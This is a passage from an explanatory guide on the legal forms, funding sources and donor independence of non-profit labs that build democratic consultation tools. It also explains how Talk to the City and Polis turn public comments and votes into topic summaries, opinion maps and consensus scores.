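In the United States, a non-profit lab usually registers as a 501(c)(3) organisation, which exempts it from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. A board controls the lab, which has no owners. It may not campaign for or against political candidates, which suits a lab whose tools need to be trusted by supporters of every party.

The AI Objectives Institute was founded in 2021. In 2024 it had seven employees and spent $1.11 million, about half of it on Talk to the City. It received non-profit status that year, according to Every.org's *Ai Objectives Institute* page, which may explain why an earlier grant reached it through another charity. New labs often need such a partner because many foundations give only to registered charities. The institute was still active in February 2026, when it sent the latest newsletter listed on Reletter's *AOI's Newsletter*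 page. Its unpaid board members in 2024 included Anders Sandberg, whose work on differential technology development is among the most detailed, so his views on the strategy are not entirely independent of the institute's.

Polis was originally the product of a start-up company, and the Computational Democracy Project took over its open-source work as a non-profit in 2018, according to Participedia's *The Computational Democracy Project* (2023). The project had six employees in 2024. It still hosts Polis and supports journalists, researchers and public servants who use it. Digital Public Goods Alliance's *The Computational Democracy Project* entry lists Polis as a verified digital public good, last evaluated in January 2026.

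The Collective Intelligence Project, another non-profit, focuses on public input into AI itself. *Democracy and AI*, a review of its work in 2025, describes two continuing programmes. Global Dialogues asks people around the world what they want from AI, and Weval turns such wishes into tests of AI models. The project's *2024 Annual Report* described its activities as "not-quite-research but not-quite-product work" and said that funders were still figuring out where to invest. Labs that make democratic tools commonly face this difficulty. A lab may spend most of a year persuading three towns to try a prototype, while research councils want publications and investors want sales.

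Jigsaw, which describes itself as an incubator within Google, avoids that difficulty because it belongs to the company. Its *Building for Agency in the AI Era* says that it is "doubling down on civic conversations", including a nationwide one for the 250th anniversary of America's founding, and promises to keep sharing research, data and code. Jigsaw has access to more money and engineers than any charity in this field, but Google can change its priorities at any time.

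University groups are good at careful studies and less suited to running a service. AI4CI (2026), a British university hub for AI and collective intelligence, has doctoral researchers and research fellows and offers project funding. A doctoral student may build an excellent tool but will usually leave after a few years, and publishing new papers helps an academic career more than maintaining servers does.

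A public body can maintain a tool for decades and has the authority to act on the results. But residents may doubt that a council will fairly summarise objections to its own housing plan, and a new government may cancel its predecessor's project.

| Legal form | Who controls the tool | How long the money lasts | Who may distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent company | Owners, through managers | As long as customers or investors pay | Residents who fear that it will sell or reuse their comments |
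| Unit of a large company | The parent company | Until the parent changes its priorities | People who distrust the parent |
| Non-profit | A board | Until grants and reserves run out, unless it earns fees | People who distrust its donors |
| University group | Lead researchers, under university and funder rules | Usually until the research grant ends | Officials who need support after the study |
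| Public body | Officials and elected politicians | Possibly decades, depending on budgets and elections | Opponents of the current government |

The last column is a judgement that local circumstances can easily reverse. People who distrust their government may prefer a university, while others may be more suspicious of a foreign-funded charity. A lab can cheaply ask residents whom they would want to handle their comments before it decides who will run the service.

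Companies can also adopt a public mission. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes the missions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which promise to benefit humanity. These organisations have quite different structures, so a user can't learn much from the similar wording about who could hold each one to its promise. Anyone assessing such a company should ask who can enforce its mission, and whether that person could lose money by doing so.

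The best legal form for differential technology development may change as the tool matures. A non-profit can take on work before anyone will pay for it, which is when it can do the most to make the tool available sooner. Once public bodies depend on the tool, a company with support contracts or a government department may be better at keeping it running. The lab then needs to keep enough control, through its contracts or licence, to stop the new operator from closing the tool to the public.

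### The grants of 2023

The AI Objectives Institute's best-documented grants came from funders worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Future of Life Institute's *AI Objectives Institute* (2023), published on 19 October, records $500,000 for Talk to the City and a second project called Moral Mirror. In a funding round earlier that year, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave the institute $492,000 for general support, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant* entry. This grant passed through another charity.

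The two grants total $992,000, equal to about 61% of the institute's 2023 income of $1.63 million, although it may not have recorded both in that year's accounts. Because Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the two donors were not fully independent, and a change of mind within one small group of people could have removed much of the recipient's funding.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave smaller amounts to more teams. In May 2023 the company's non-profit parent offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in how the public could help decide the rules that AI systems follow. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. One winning team brought together vTaiwan, a civic-technology community that had used Polis for years, and Chatham House, a British policy institute. OpenAI said from the start that it did not intend the experiments to be binding.

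In January 2024 OpenAI published lessons from the ten projects and announced an internal team, Collective Alignment, to collect public input on how its models behave. In August 2025 it reported that it had surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and used the results to make some changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should act. The million dollars paid for prototypes and probably helped persuade OpenAI to continue the work. But the work moved from ten outside teams to one inside the company, and OpenAI still decides how to use the public's input.

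The Computational Democracy Project's income fell from about $400,000 in 2022 to $64,494 in 2023. It spent $536,510 that year and ended it with reserves for about five more months. In 2024 its income rose to $2.38 million, although its spending barely changed. Its software, Polis, was one of the world's best-known democratic tools throughout this period, so the project's income didn't follow the value of what it built.

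A funder judging such a lab should look at its reserves as well as its work. A grant in late 2023 might have prevented layoffs. By the end of 2024, the project had enough money to cover almost four years of spending, so another grant of the same size would have gained time only if it let the project do new work or get work done sooner.

### Funding programmes in 2025 and 2026

Foundations now offer money for democratic uses of AI under several names. Ten of them, including the MacArthur Foundation, launched Humanity AI in October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years to give people more influence over AI. Democracy is one of its priorities, but it also covers work, education, culture and security. One early grant of $2 million went to the AI Now Institute, which studies and criticises the AI industry, according to Longterm Wiki's *Funding Round* entry. MacArthur also gave $600,000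 over three years to a news organisation covering technology and democracy, according to the foundation's *Tech Policy Press* page, but neither grant paid for a consultation tool.

The Packard Foundation's *The Change Org Charitable Foundation* page lists a grant of $250,000 over 12 months, starting in 2026, for an AI tool to help policymakers better understand public opinion through citizens' assemblies. Its *Protect Democracy Project* page lists a grant from the same year of $600,000 over 40 months to Protect Democracy, an American group that opposes authoritarianism. The first grant pays nearly $21,000 a month and the second only $15,000, but the second is for general support, so Protect Democracy can change its plans without asking permission.

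Protect Democracy runs the AI for Democracy Action Lab, which helps partners develop civic tools and share lessons from failures and successes. Packard's grant supports the whole organisation, so the group may spend it on lawsuits rather than the lab. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* describes support for 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries, with money from 17 funding partners. Much of the supported work is campaigning, legal action and research, and more than half of the organisations work on social or environmental justice.

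A lab that builds democratic tools therefore competes with many other good causes, even for money from funds with "democracy" in their name. The AI & Democracy Foundation describes a more targeted approach on its *For funders* page. It keeps a map of missing "democratic capabilities" and coordinates what it calls ARPA-style programmes, named after the American research agencies in which a manager sets a difficult technical goal and pays several teams to pursue it. This suits differential technology development because the manager can start from a specific risk and a date instead of waiting for applications.

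Governments spend far more, but mostly on computing and models. The European Union's AI Continent Action Plan of 2025 includes an initiative to mobilise €200 billion, and in June 2026 the EU added measures to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. Cominassi and Bani, in *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, argue that these plans secure Europe's capacity without deciding what it is for. They want democratic decisions about who pays for AI, who controls it and what purposes it serves.

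A small lab could benefit from public investment in open models. Spain's ALIA project, announced in January 2025, uses a public supercomputer in Barcelona to train open language models that work in Spanish, Catalan, Valencian, Basque and Galician. If the models summarise accurately enough, a lab could use them for a consultation in Galicia without depending on an American company. However, the lab would still need other funding to pay its staff.

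Public funding can also end quickly. The closure of US foreign aid harmed democracy organisations around the world in 2025, and International IDEA's *Global Democracy Coalition strengthens worldwide alliances* describes a survey of the damage. Labs that had never received American aid were affected too, because organisations that lost it now apply to the same foundations.

### A yearly budget for five people

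This budget is invented, but readers can check several of its figures against the two tax filings. The lab has a director on $140,000, two engineers on $130,000 each, a researcher on $100,000 and an organiser on $90,000 who works with towns and residents.

| Item | Yearly cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $590,000 | Five full-time staff |
| Payroll taxes and benefits | $88,500 | 15% of pay |
| Model use | $39,000 | $15,000 for analysis, $24,000 for coding agents |
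| Hosting | $20,000 | Servers, storage and backups |
| Field work | $120,000 | Four consultations at $30,000 each |
| Administration | $32,500 | Accounting, legal advice and insurance |
| **Total** | **$890,000** | |

The 15% for taxes and benefits is close to what the AI Objectives Institute paid in 2024. The hosting figure is close to the $21,126 that the Computational Democracy Project spent on information technology while running Polis for users worldwide. The budget for each consultation includes $15,000 to pay 300 participants $50 each, and another $15,000 for recruitment, interpreters, rooms and travel.

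Analyzing a consultation costs little. Suppose it produces 10,000 comments of 150 tokens each, or 1.5 million tokens in total (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). If the software processes every comment ten times to find, group and check the themes, it processes 15 million tokens. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, one analysis costs $75. The lab could run 200 a year, most of them tests, for $15,000. The other $24,000 is for coding agents, assuming each engineer uses $1,000 worth a month.

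Staff costs make up 76% of the invented lab's budget, and model use only about 4%. The AI Objectives Institute spent 96% of its money on employees and fees for outside services, and less than 1% on software and information technology. If model prices doubled, the invented lab's total would rise to $929,000, and a $500,000 grant would run out only about nine days sooner.

| Grant | Amount | How long it would pay for this lab |
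|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | $500,000 | 6.7 months |
| OpenAI, 2023 | $100,000 | 6 weeks |
| Packard Foundation, 2026, for the assemblies tool | $250,000 | 3.4 months |
| Packard Foundation, 2026, for Protect Democracy | $600,000 | 8.1 months |

A $500,000 grant would therefore run out in less than seven months. If a town takes nine months to approve a new tool, the lab will have laid off its organiser before the first consultation. At 2024 spending levels, the same grant would have lasted the AI Objectives Institute a little over five months and the Computational Democracy Project almost eleven. A lab that relies on grants of this size must find nearly two a year, which leaves staff less time to work on the tool. Fundraising accounted for 5% of the AI Objectives Institute's spending in 2024 and 12% of the Computational Democracy Project's.

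Funders who want tools in use sooner should match the length of a grant to the slowest step, which is often getting the public body's approval. A smaller team with two years of secure funding may get a tool into use before a larger team with seven months of funding.

### The dispute over gifts from AI companies

AI companies could soon have more to give than all of these foundations. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approved. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the company was valued at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, which would make the stake worth almost $50 billion on paper. Anthropic's seven co-founders also say they will give away 80% of their own equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a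 Charitable Windfall*. Olson (2026) expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations (*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*).

Smaller programmes are already under way. Varela's *AI Industry Philanthropy and the Future of Nonprofit Independence* describes a new $50 million commitment from OpenAI's foundation. It also describes Claude Corps, a $150 million Anthropic initiative that gives non-profits trained fellows, grants and AI tools. Fortune (2026) reports that at least 400 organisations will each receive a $10,000 grant and free credits for Anthropic's model, Claude. For 400 organisations, the grants come to $4 million, less than 3% of the programme. Most of the rest presumably pays for the fellows, the tools and administration.

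Labs have clear reasons to accept help from AI companies. Non-profits have lost public funding while demand for their help has grown, and Varela thinks arguably no group needs free AI tools and expert staff more. A trained fellow could be especially valuable to a five-person lab, because staff are its largest cost. Companies may also pay for work that falls between research and product, which other funders find hard to classify. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed Anthropic's pledge but warned the company against assuming that success in technology makes it wise about charity.

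The free credits would cover only a small part of such a lab's costs. In the budget above, unlimited free use of models would save at most $39,000, and the $10,000 grant would fund the lab for about four days. A lab that redesigned its software around one company's model to get these benefits could easily spend more than it saved.

Critics worry more about donors' influence. A lab that hopes for a second grant will notice which projects the donor likes, so a company can change the lab's plans without giving orders. Anthropic has ruled out support for lobbying and political giving, but Pollard and Grantham-Philips found that the companies had not settled how transparent their programmes would be or who would choose the beneficiaries. Until they do, a lab cannot tell whether a consultation on AI regulation would hurt its chances of funding.

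The source of funding matters more for DTD than for most charitable work. AI companies build the technology whose risks such a lab wants to reduce, so they may be willing to pay for protective tools but have less reason to support efforts to slow anything down. A company might sponsor a consultation on bus routes but be less willing to sponsor one that asks residents whether to refuse a data centre, which is the kind of decision where an independent tool would be most useful.

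An undisclosed tie to a funder can damage trust even when the work is good. The non-profit research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI paid for it and had access to most of the problems, but many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know about the company's role until December 2024. Epoch later said its contract had restricted what it could disclose, and accepted that it should have insisted on more openness. Residents who discovered a similar arrangement behind a consultation would have good reason to doubt the results.

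A lab that relies on a company's products also risks losing access to them. In 2024 the Computational Democracy Project connected Polis to Google's Perspective API, a free service that flags toxic comments for human moderators. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will shut down after 31 December 2026 and that Google will not offer direct help with moving to a replacement. Polis can work without it because people make the final decisions about comments. A tool that needed one company's model to produce its summaries would be much harder to keep running if the company withdrew that model.

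In *AI and Nonprofit Strategic Independence*, Fine is more optimistic about these products. She argues that AI now lets non-profits build software for which they used to depend on commercial suppliers. She gives the example of a small charity's founder who once paid a developer $7,000 for a website and could not afford to add a map. In 2026 the founder added it herself, using code written by Claude. This reduces the charity's dependence on developers, and it can keep the code if it stops using Claude. But a democratic tool that calls a model every time it summarises a comment still depends on that model.

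### What protects independence

A lab can protect itself by limiting the share of its budget that comes from any single donor. Refusing all company money would be simplest, but it would leave some labs with no money and others dependent on one wealthy individual. If the five-person lab accepts no more than 25% of its budget, or $222,500, from one source, losing its largest donor still leaves enough income for nine months of the year. A reserve of three months' spending then gives it a full year to find a replacement. Connected donors, such as a foundation and its co-founder, should count as one.

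The terms of a gift matter as well as its size. The AI Now Institute says its funding generally supports its broad goals rather than specific projects, and that it does not let funders dictate its research areas or influence its findings. Any organisation can publish such a statement, so a lab should write the same terms into its contracts with donors. Donors should have no right to block publication, see residents' raw comments or keep the agreement secret.

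Publishing donation amounts lets outsiders judge how much a lab depends on each donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* page now lists every donation of $70,000 or more, with its date and often its purpose. It shows that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, gave $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Readers can use the list to see where to look for bias, though publishing it does not make Epoch less dependent on that donor.

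A lab can also test whether it could switch models. Once or twice a year, it could repeat a past consultation with another supplier's model, and again with an open model that it can run itself. By the estimate above, each repeat would cost about $75 in model use and take some staff time to compare the results. If the results are much worse, the lab learns how dependent it has become on its current model while it still has time to respond.

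Towns that rely on the tool also need protection in case the lab itself fails. If the invented lab lost most of its income, it could keep one engineer, its servers and its basic administration for $202,000 a year. If it set aside half of that, it could promise six months' notice, enough for most towns to finish a consultation and move their data elsewhere.

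## Building tools that map what many people say

Much of a lab's work goes into shortening thousands of comments without changing what people meant. Talk to the City uses an LLM to interpret what people write, while Polis calculates its map from votes, which doesn't require interpreting language.

Either method can misrepresent people. An LLM may misread a comment, while votes don't capture opinions that nobody put into a statement. The choice of method affects fidelity (how accurately the result reflects what all the participants said), the cost of the analysis, and whether someone else could repeat it and get the same answer.

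### Five comments in Talk to the City

Talk to the City grew out of a conversation between Anders Sandberg and the computer scientist Peter Eckersley about using AI to find out what large populations want. Sandberg recalls this in a comment on *Talk to the City*, a page of notes by the Japanese user nishio. The AI Objectives Institute began designing the tool in February 2023. Its *Process Card* (2024) describes the tool's pipeline, a series of steps in which each step uses the output of the one before.

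The following example is invented. A town asks what should change about its buses and receives five replies.

| Resident | Reply |
|---|---|
| Ana | The last number 7 leaves at nine, so I can't take evening shifts at the hospital. |
| Ben | Run the 7 until midnight. And put a shelter at the station stop. |
| Chloe | People say later buses would bring trouble to our street. I've lived there thirty years and never seen any. |
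| Dev | Four of us pay more on the bus than in a taxi. |
| Ella | Don't waste money on empty night buses. Spend it on the school run. |

The town puts the replies into a spreadsheet, one per row. The tool also accepts interview transcripts, blog posts and Polis data, and a row can include a link to the moment in a video when someone made the point. The software cannot identify people who did not reply. The institute assumes that whoever creates the report has surveyed a reasonably representative sample.

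Next, an LLM extracts claims, which are short statements that each express one opinion. Ben and Ella each made two points, so the five replies produce seven claims. The tool then sorts the claims into topics and subtopics.

| Claim | Resident | Topic and subtopic |
|---|---|---|
| The number 7 stops too early for evening workers | Ana | Timetable: evenings |
| The number 7 should run until midnight | Ben | Timetable: evenings |
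| Fears of trouble from later buses are unfounded | Chloe | Timetable: evenings |
| Night buses would waste money | Ella | Timetable: evenings |
| The town should spend more on the school run | Ella | Timetable: schools |
| The station stop needs a shelter | Ben | Comfort and cost: shelters |
| The bus costs a family more than a taxi | Dev | Comfort and cost: fares |

Chloe's reply is the hardest to process. A careless reading would attribute to her the claim that later buses bring trouble, which she rejects. *Finding cruxes in T3C*, a developer's report on a later version of the tool, describes a real error of this kind. The LLM attributed to the writer Katja Grace the view that work on making AI more capable was crucial for learning how to make it safe. It copied the supporting quotation correctly, but the quotation came from a list of other people's opinions that Grace was answering.

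The tool then merges duplicates. Ana's and Ben's claims about the number 7 might become "The number 7 should run later", with two supporters. This shortens the report but loses Ana's reason and Ben's exact time. If the tool also merged in Chloe's claim, the report would wrongly show a majority, three of the five residents, asking for later buses, when Chloe had only dismissed an argument against them.

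Finally, the LLM writes summaries. A good summary would report that two residents want the number 7 bus to run later and that one, Ella, opposes spending money on night buses. "Residents want later buses" would be shorter but would omit Ella's objection.

Each summary links to its claims, and each claim links to the words behind it, so a reader can check the LLM's work. The link needs to open the whole reply, though. Chloe did write "later buses would bring trouble to our street", so a reader who saw only those words would think the mistaken claim was correct. The AI Objectives Institute's *tttc-turbo documentation* describes a button for reporting a claim as inaccurate, misfiled or not part of the data. When the institute wrote the documentation, only the last option worked.

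Whoever creates the report can rewrite the instructions for every step. The institute found four settings most useful: the number of groups, suggested main themes, the length of quotations and how readily the tool merges similar claims. These settings influence what the public appears to have said. If the town suggested "timetable" and "safety" as the main themes, Dev's complaint about fares would have no obvious place. A lab should therefore publish the instructions with every report.

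### Vectors or an LLM for the topics

The early and later versions of Talk to the City both use an LLM to extract claims, but they build topics differently. The AI Objectives Institute's early product page, *Talk to the City*, describes software that arranges similar arguments into clusters on a map. Software can do this by turning each claim into a vector, a long list of numbers calculated so that claims with similar meanings have similar numbers.

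nishio identifies the clustering technique as BERTopic, which combines two methods. UMAP reduces the hundreds of numbers in each vector to a few, while trying to keep similar claims close together. HDBSCAN then looks for crowded areas and treats each as a topic.

In the bus example, Ben's call for buses until midnight and Ella's objection to night buses would probably be close together, because vectors of this kind usually capture what a sentence is about better than whether its writer is for or against it. Ben's request for a shelter might end up isolated. HDBSCAN leaves isolated points out of every group, so a view that only one person expressed could disappear from the list of topics.

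In the later versions, "turbo" and its successor T3C, the LLM creates the topics itself. T3C first sorts the comments by topic and then writes claims, each with an exact quotation. It can give "shelters" a heading even if only Ben mentioned them, and it can separate people who want night buses from people who don't.

| | Vectors build the topics | The LLM builds the topics |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Clustering costs almost nothing once the LLM has extracted the claims | The LLM has to process the text again to sort and merge it |
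| Repeatability | The same claims and settings give the same groups, if the lab fixes the random starting point | Topics can change between runs, or when the supplier updates the model |
| Fidelity | Supporters and opponents often share a group, and isolated views may drop out | The LLM can separate positions and keep isolated views, but may misfile claims |

The difference in cost mattered more in 2024 than it does now. That year, the AI Objectives Institute reported that using GPT-4 to analyse about 100 paragraph-long responses usually cost less than $10. At $10 per hundred, ten thousand responses would have cost $1,000, compared with the $75 estimated for the five-person lab's consultations. Speed is rarely a problem either. According to the instructions in GainForest's copy of the *Talk to the City* code, a report takes between 30 seconds and 15 minutes.

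A lab that lets the LLM build the topics therefore mainly gives up repeatability. Residents may reasonably distrust a town that runs the analysis five times and publishes the version it likes best. The early version only partly avoids this problem, because its LLM may extract slightly different claims each time. A lab can reduce the problem by saving the first list of topics and requiring every later run to use it. The public can then see the list, and any change in the results has to come from how the LLM sorted the claims into topics.

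For most consultations, the LLM's topics are probably worth the loss, since people with unusual views are the easiest to overlook. But the institute found that up to 10% of the claims in its early reports were redundant or misfiled, and it advises readers to treat the results as "accurate but not precise".

### Guessing who disagrees

T3C reports normally put the most common claims first, which makes disagreements hard to find. *Finding cruxes in T3C* describes a prototype that adds a step to find them. For each subtopic, the LLM writes a "crux", a new statement meant to divide the participants as evenly as possible. It then lists who would agree and who would disagree, and explains why.

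For the evening buses, the crux might be "The town should pay for late buses even if few people use them". The LLM would probably put Ana and Ben on one side and Ella on the other, and leave out Chloe and Dev. But none of the residents wrote that sentence, and Ben might well change his mind if he learned that the midnight bus would carry two passengers.

The prototype also compares cruxes in pairs to find where opinions diverge most. For each person, a pair scores 1 if they agree with one crux and disagree with the other, 0 if they take the same position on both, and 0.5 if their position on either is unknown. As a result, a pair on which nobody has expressed an opinion can appear more controversial than one on which people are known to differ. Across five residents, the first pair totals 2.5, while a pair totals only 2 if two residents agree with one crux and disagree with the other and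 three take the same position on both.

A lab could fix this by counting only people with known positions, but it would still be relying on the LLM's guesses. It could instead show people the statement and ask what they think, as Polis does.

### From votes to a map in Polis

A Polis conversation begins when the convener, the organisation running the consultation, writes some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but can't reply to anyone else's, which makes it harder to drag the discussion off topic.

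In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 conversations with at least 100 participants each. The median conversation had 332 participants, 128 statements and about 32 votes per participant. Conveners typically wrote 23 of the statements before opening the conversation.

*Polis* (2021), by Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, explains how the software processes votes. It makes a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most cells are empty, because few people vote on everything. The software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. If six people agree, two disagree and two pass, the average is 0.4, and everyone who hasn't voted on the statement gets 0.4. The software leaves out people with fewer than seven votes, since there is too little data on them.

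Each participant now has a row of perhaps a hundred numbers, too many to picture. Polis reduces them to two by principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the combination of statements on which participants differ most, and then the combination that accounts for as much of the remaining difference as possible. These become the two axes of the opinion map, where people who vote alike appear close together.

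Filling in missing votes with averages makes people who vote on few statements look more moderate than they are. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the total number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 32 of 128 statements ends up twice as far from the centre as before. Small and colleagues call the correction somewhat ad hoc. It can overcorrect, because Polis tends to show the most divisive statements early.

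A map with two axes also leaves a lot out. In a 2015 Taiwanese conversation about whether to allow Uber, the first axis separated Uber's supporters from its opponents and captured 22% of the variation in votes, and the second captured another 6.2%. The map showed the main division clearly but left out nearly three quarters of the variation.

Polis finds opinion groups with k-means clustering. It places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The software tries two to five groups and picks the number that best combines closeness within groups with distance between them. It switches to a new number only after that number scores best four times in a row, which keeps the display from flickering.

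K-means is old and can find only simple patterns. The Computational Democracy Project defends it in *Opinion Groups* as predictable and easy to interpret, and acknowledges that there is no single right way to find groups. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, complains that researchers have written much about what such platforms should achieve but almost nothing about which algorithms they should use.

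The number of groups, which press and research reports often lead with, deserves particular caution because it depends partly on the software. Polis always divides participants into at least two groups, even if they broadly agree. It also starts each calculation from the previous one, so the result depends on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations and got the same number in 70, more groups in 33 and fewer in 9. He claims only that the final votes don't determine the number of groups, not that his numbers are better.

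He also could not reconstruct who belonged to which group, because the downloadable data omit the intermediate steps. Polis's results are therefore harder to reproduce than one would expect from its simple mathematics. A lab building a similar tool could save every step, or run one final calculation from scratch after voting closes and publish the result.

### The group-informed consensus score

A simple ranking by total agreement would let a large group outvote a small one on every statement. Polis therefore calculates a group-informed consensus score, which is high only if every opinion group tends to agree. For each group, it first estimates how likely a member is to agree with the statement:

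(agreeing votes + 1) / (votes + 2)

It then multiplies all the groups' estimates together. The 2021 paper and The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* give the same formula. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate ½ when nobody in a group has voted, and prevent one or two votes from producing an estimate of 0 or 1. A pass counts as a vote but not as agreement, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

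Suppose that group A has eight members, group B has two, and everyone votes on both of these statements.

| | Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Overall | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 9/10 = 0.9 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Statement 2 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 70% | 6/10 = 0.6 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.45 |

Statement 1 is more popular, but statement 2 scores twice as high because it has support in both groups. The difference grows with more people. If both groups were ten times as large and voted in the same proportions, statement 1 would score about 0.04 and statement 2 about 0.59. The added 1 and 2 would matter much less, so the opposition of all twenty people in group B would count almost as a veto.

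In the Uber conversation, participants broadly supported a statement that the government should respond to Uber by supervising taxis better, so that passengers would get the same quality from both. Nearly everyone, including taxi drivers, saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve transport. This agreement is easy to miss in a debate about whether to allow or ban the company.

Scores from different conversations are not comparable. A statement with 75% support in every group scores about 0.56 with two groups but only 0.24 with five, because each extra group multiplies the score by another number below 1.

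A high score also doesn't mean that most people in each group agree. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with groups of 70 and 30 people and two statements that each have 60 supporters. If 60% of each group supports a statement, the product of the two groups' support rates is 0.36. If the whole small group supports it but only 30 of the 70 people in the large group do, the product is 0.43. Polis would rank the second statement higher, although most of the large group doesn't support it. A council looking for common ground should therefore read each group's percentage as well as the score.

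Their main objection is that the Polis score depends on a single way of dividing people into groups. They tested the score on surveys in which French voters marked every presidential candidate they approved of. In 2007 the centrist François Bayrou had the approval of 47% of voters, drawn from across the political spectrum, but the Polis method ranked him 11th of 12 candidates. The groups it had found happened not to reflect the divisions he bridged.

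One of their alternatives, called pairwise disagreement, avoids fixed groups. To score a statement, the software divides people by whether they approve of each of the other statements in turn. For each split, it checks how much support the statement being scored has on both sides. It then averages the results, giving more weight to even splits. A statement scores well if its supporters disagree about many other things. One bad grouping can't ruin the ranking, but the method is harder to explain to a town meeting than "both groups agreed".

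Blair and colleagues also hid some of the French votes to imitate the gaps in Polis data. When few votes remained, the Polis ranking ran partly opposite to the true one, while their own measures stayed stable. The test was probably too harsh, because they kept the rule of dropping anyone with fewer than seven votes. With 12 or 16 candidates and 15% of votes visible, a typical voter would have had only about two, so the rule would have excluded nearly everyone. Real Polis participants vote about 30 times, so the score should do better in practice. The Bayrou result is stronger evidence because it came from complete data.

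### Choosing what participants see

With over a hundred statements and about 30 votes per person, the order of the statements matters. Polis chooses the next one at random but gives some a much higher chance. The weight is

[a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

where a and p are the estimated shares of people who agree and pass, E is how strongly the statement separates people on the map, and S is the number of votes it has received. The last term gives new statements a chance. It starts at 9 and falls to 3 after ten votes.

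The formula heavily favours popular statements. Take two statements that have ten votes each and separate people equally well. If all ten votes on the first are agreements and all ten on the second are disagreements, a is 11/12 for the first and 1/12 for the second. Squaring makes Polis 121 times as likely to show the first. Helping a consultation find agreement is a reasonable aim, but a statement whose first ten voters happen to disagree with it may never be shown to the people who would have supported it.

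Gelauff found that between March 2025 and July 2026 a bug made Polis ignore these weights and show every statement with equal probability. He could discover this because the code was open source, but the downloaded data did not record which statements each participant saw. A lab that logs this can find such a bug within days.

Conveners also affect exposure through moderation. In some of Gelauff's conversations they let few new statements through, and the median participant voted on 93% of the available statements, compared with 15% in the others. People spent about the same time in both, but cast slightly more votes when they could finish the list. This may be because finishing a short list is more satisfying, though Gelauff has no experimental evidence for this. A short list gives fuller data but leaves less room for ideas the convener didn't expect.

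### Combining the two designs

Polis takes very little computing power to run. raykyri's *Polis Analysis & Simulation*, a browser version, can process data from hundreds or thousands of participants in about a second. But according to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023), a successful conversation needs dozens of hours of expert analysis before someone like a mayor can use the results. Talk to the City automates that analysis, but it relies on an LLM to interpret what people meant.

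A combined tool could use each method where it is stronger. The LLM would only word the claims, and the software would calculate support from real votes. In the bus example, the LLM would turn the five replies into seven short claims, and all five residents would vote on them. Dev, who had written only about fares, could say what he thinks of night buses. If the LLM had wrongly produced "Later buses would bring trouble", Chloe could disagree with it, and the map would still place her correctly.

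The drawback is that residents have to take part twice, and many won't come back. Gelauff found that only about 8.5% of Polis participants could be identified as returning for another session, although people who switched devices would look like new participants. A lab could avoid most of this loss by extracting claims while the consultation is open and showing them to later arrivals. The earliest participants would still miss later statements, as they do in Polis now.

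### A company's model or an open-weight one

A lab can pay to use a company's model over the internet or run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to download. Talk to the City was designed to use company models. The turbo version required an OpenAI account, and the later instructions call for an API key from either OpenAI or Anthropic.

A company's model is the quickest way to start, because the lab can use a strong model immediately without special hardware. But the comments leave the lab's computers, and the company can change or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the lab can keep the comments on its own machines and use exactly the same version for years. Outsiders can also download the model and repeat the analysis, although small numerical differences between computers may change some answers. But developers of open-weight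 models often keep the training data secret, so outsiders cannot trace why a model treats one dialect or political view less accurately.

Open-weight models are free to download, but running them costs money. If a suitable server costs $12 an hour, a lab that rents one for five hours pays $60 for an analysis, about the same as the $75 it would pay a company. Renting the server all month costs $8,760, which would buy about 117 analyses from the company. A small lab should rent by the hour or pay a hosting firm that runs open-weight models for many customers. The hosting firm would see the comments, but the lab could run the same model elsewhere if the firm closed.

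The choice between a company's model and one the lab runs itself should usually depend on how sensitive the comments are. If residents are commenting on bus timetables and expect their comments to be published, a company's model is fine if it makes fewer mistakes. People surveyed in a refugee camp could be in serious danger if their words leaked, so the lab should accept a somewhat weaker model that it can run itself. The lab should also test models in the participants' own language, since a model that summarises English well may do poorly in Galician.

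Differential technology development gives labs another reason to start with whichever model works soonest and make it easy to replace. The AI Objectives Institute's guide to the current *Talk to the City* code shows the LLM processing on a separate server from the web pages and stored reports. This arrangement lets a lab change models without rebuilding the rest, though it will have to adjust and retest the instructions it gives the model.

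### What newer models change

Early designs had to work around the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In their 2023 experiments with Polis comments, Small and colleagues used a version of Claude limited to about 8,000 tokens, so they had it find topics in one batch of comments at a time and then merge the lists.

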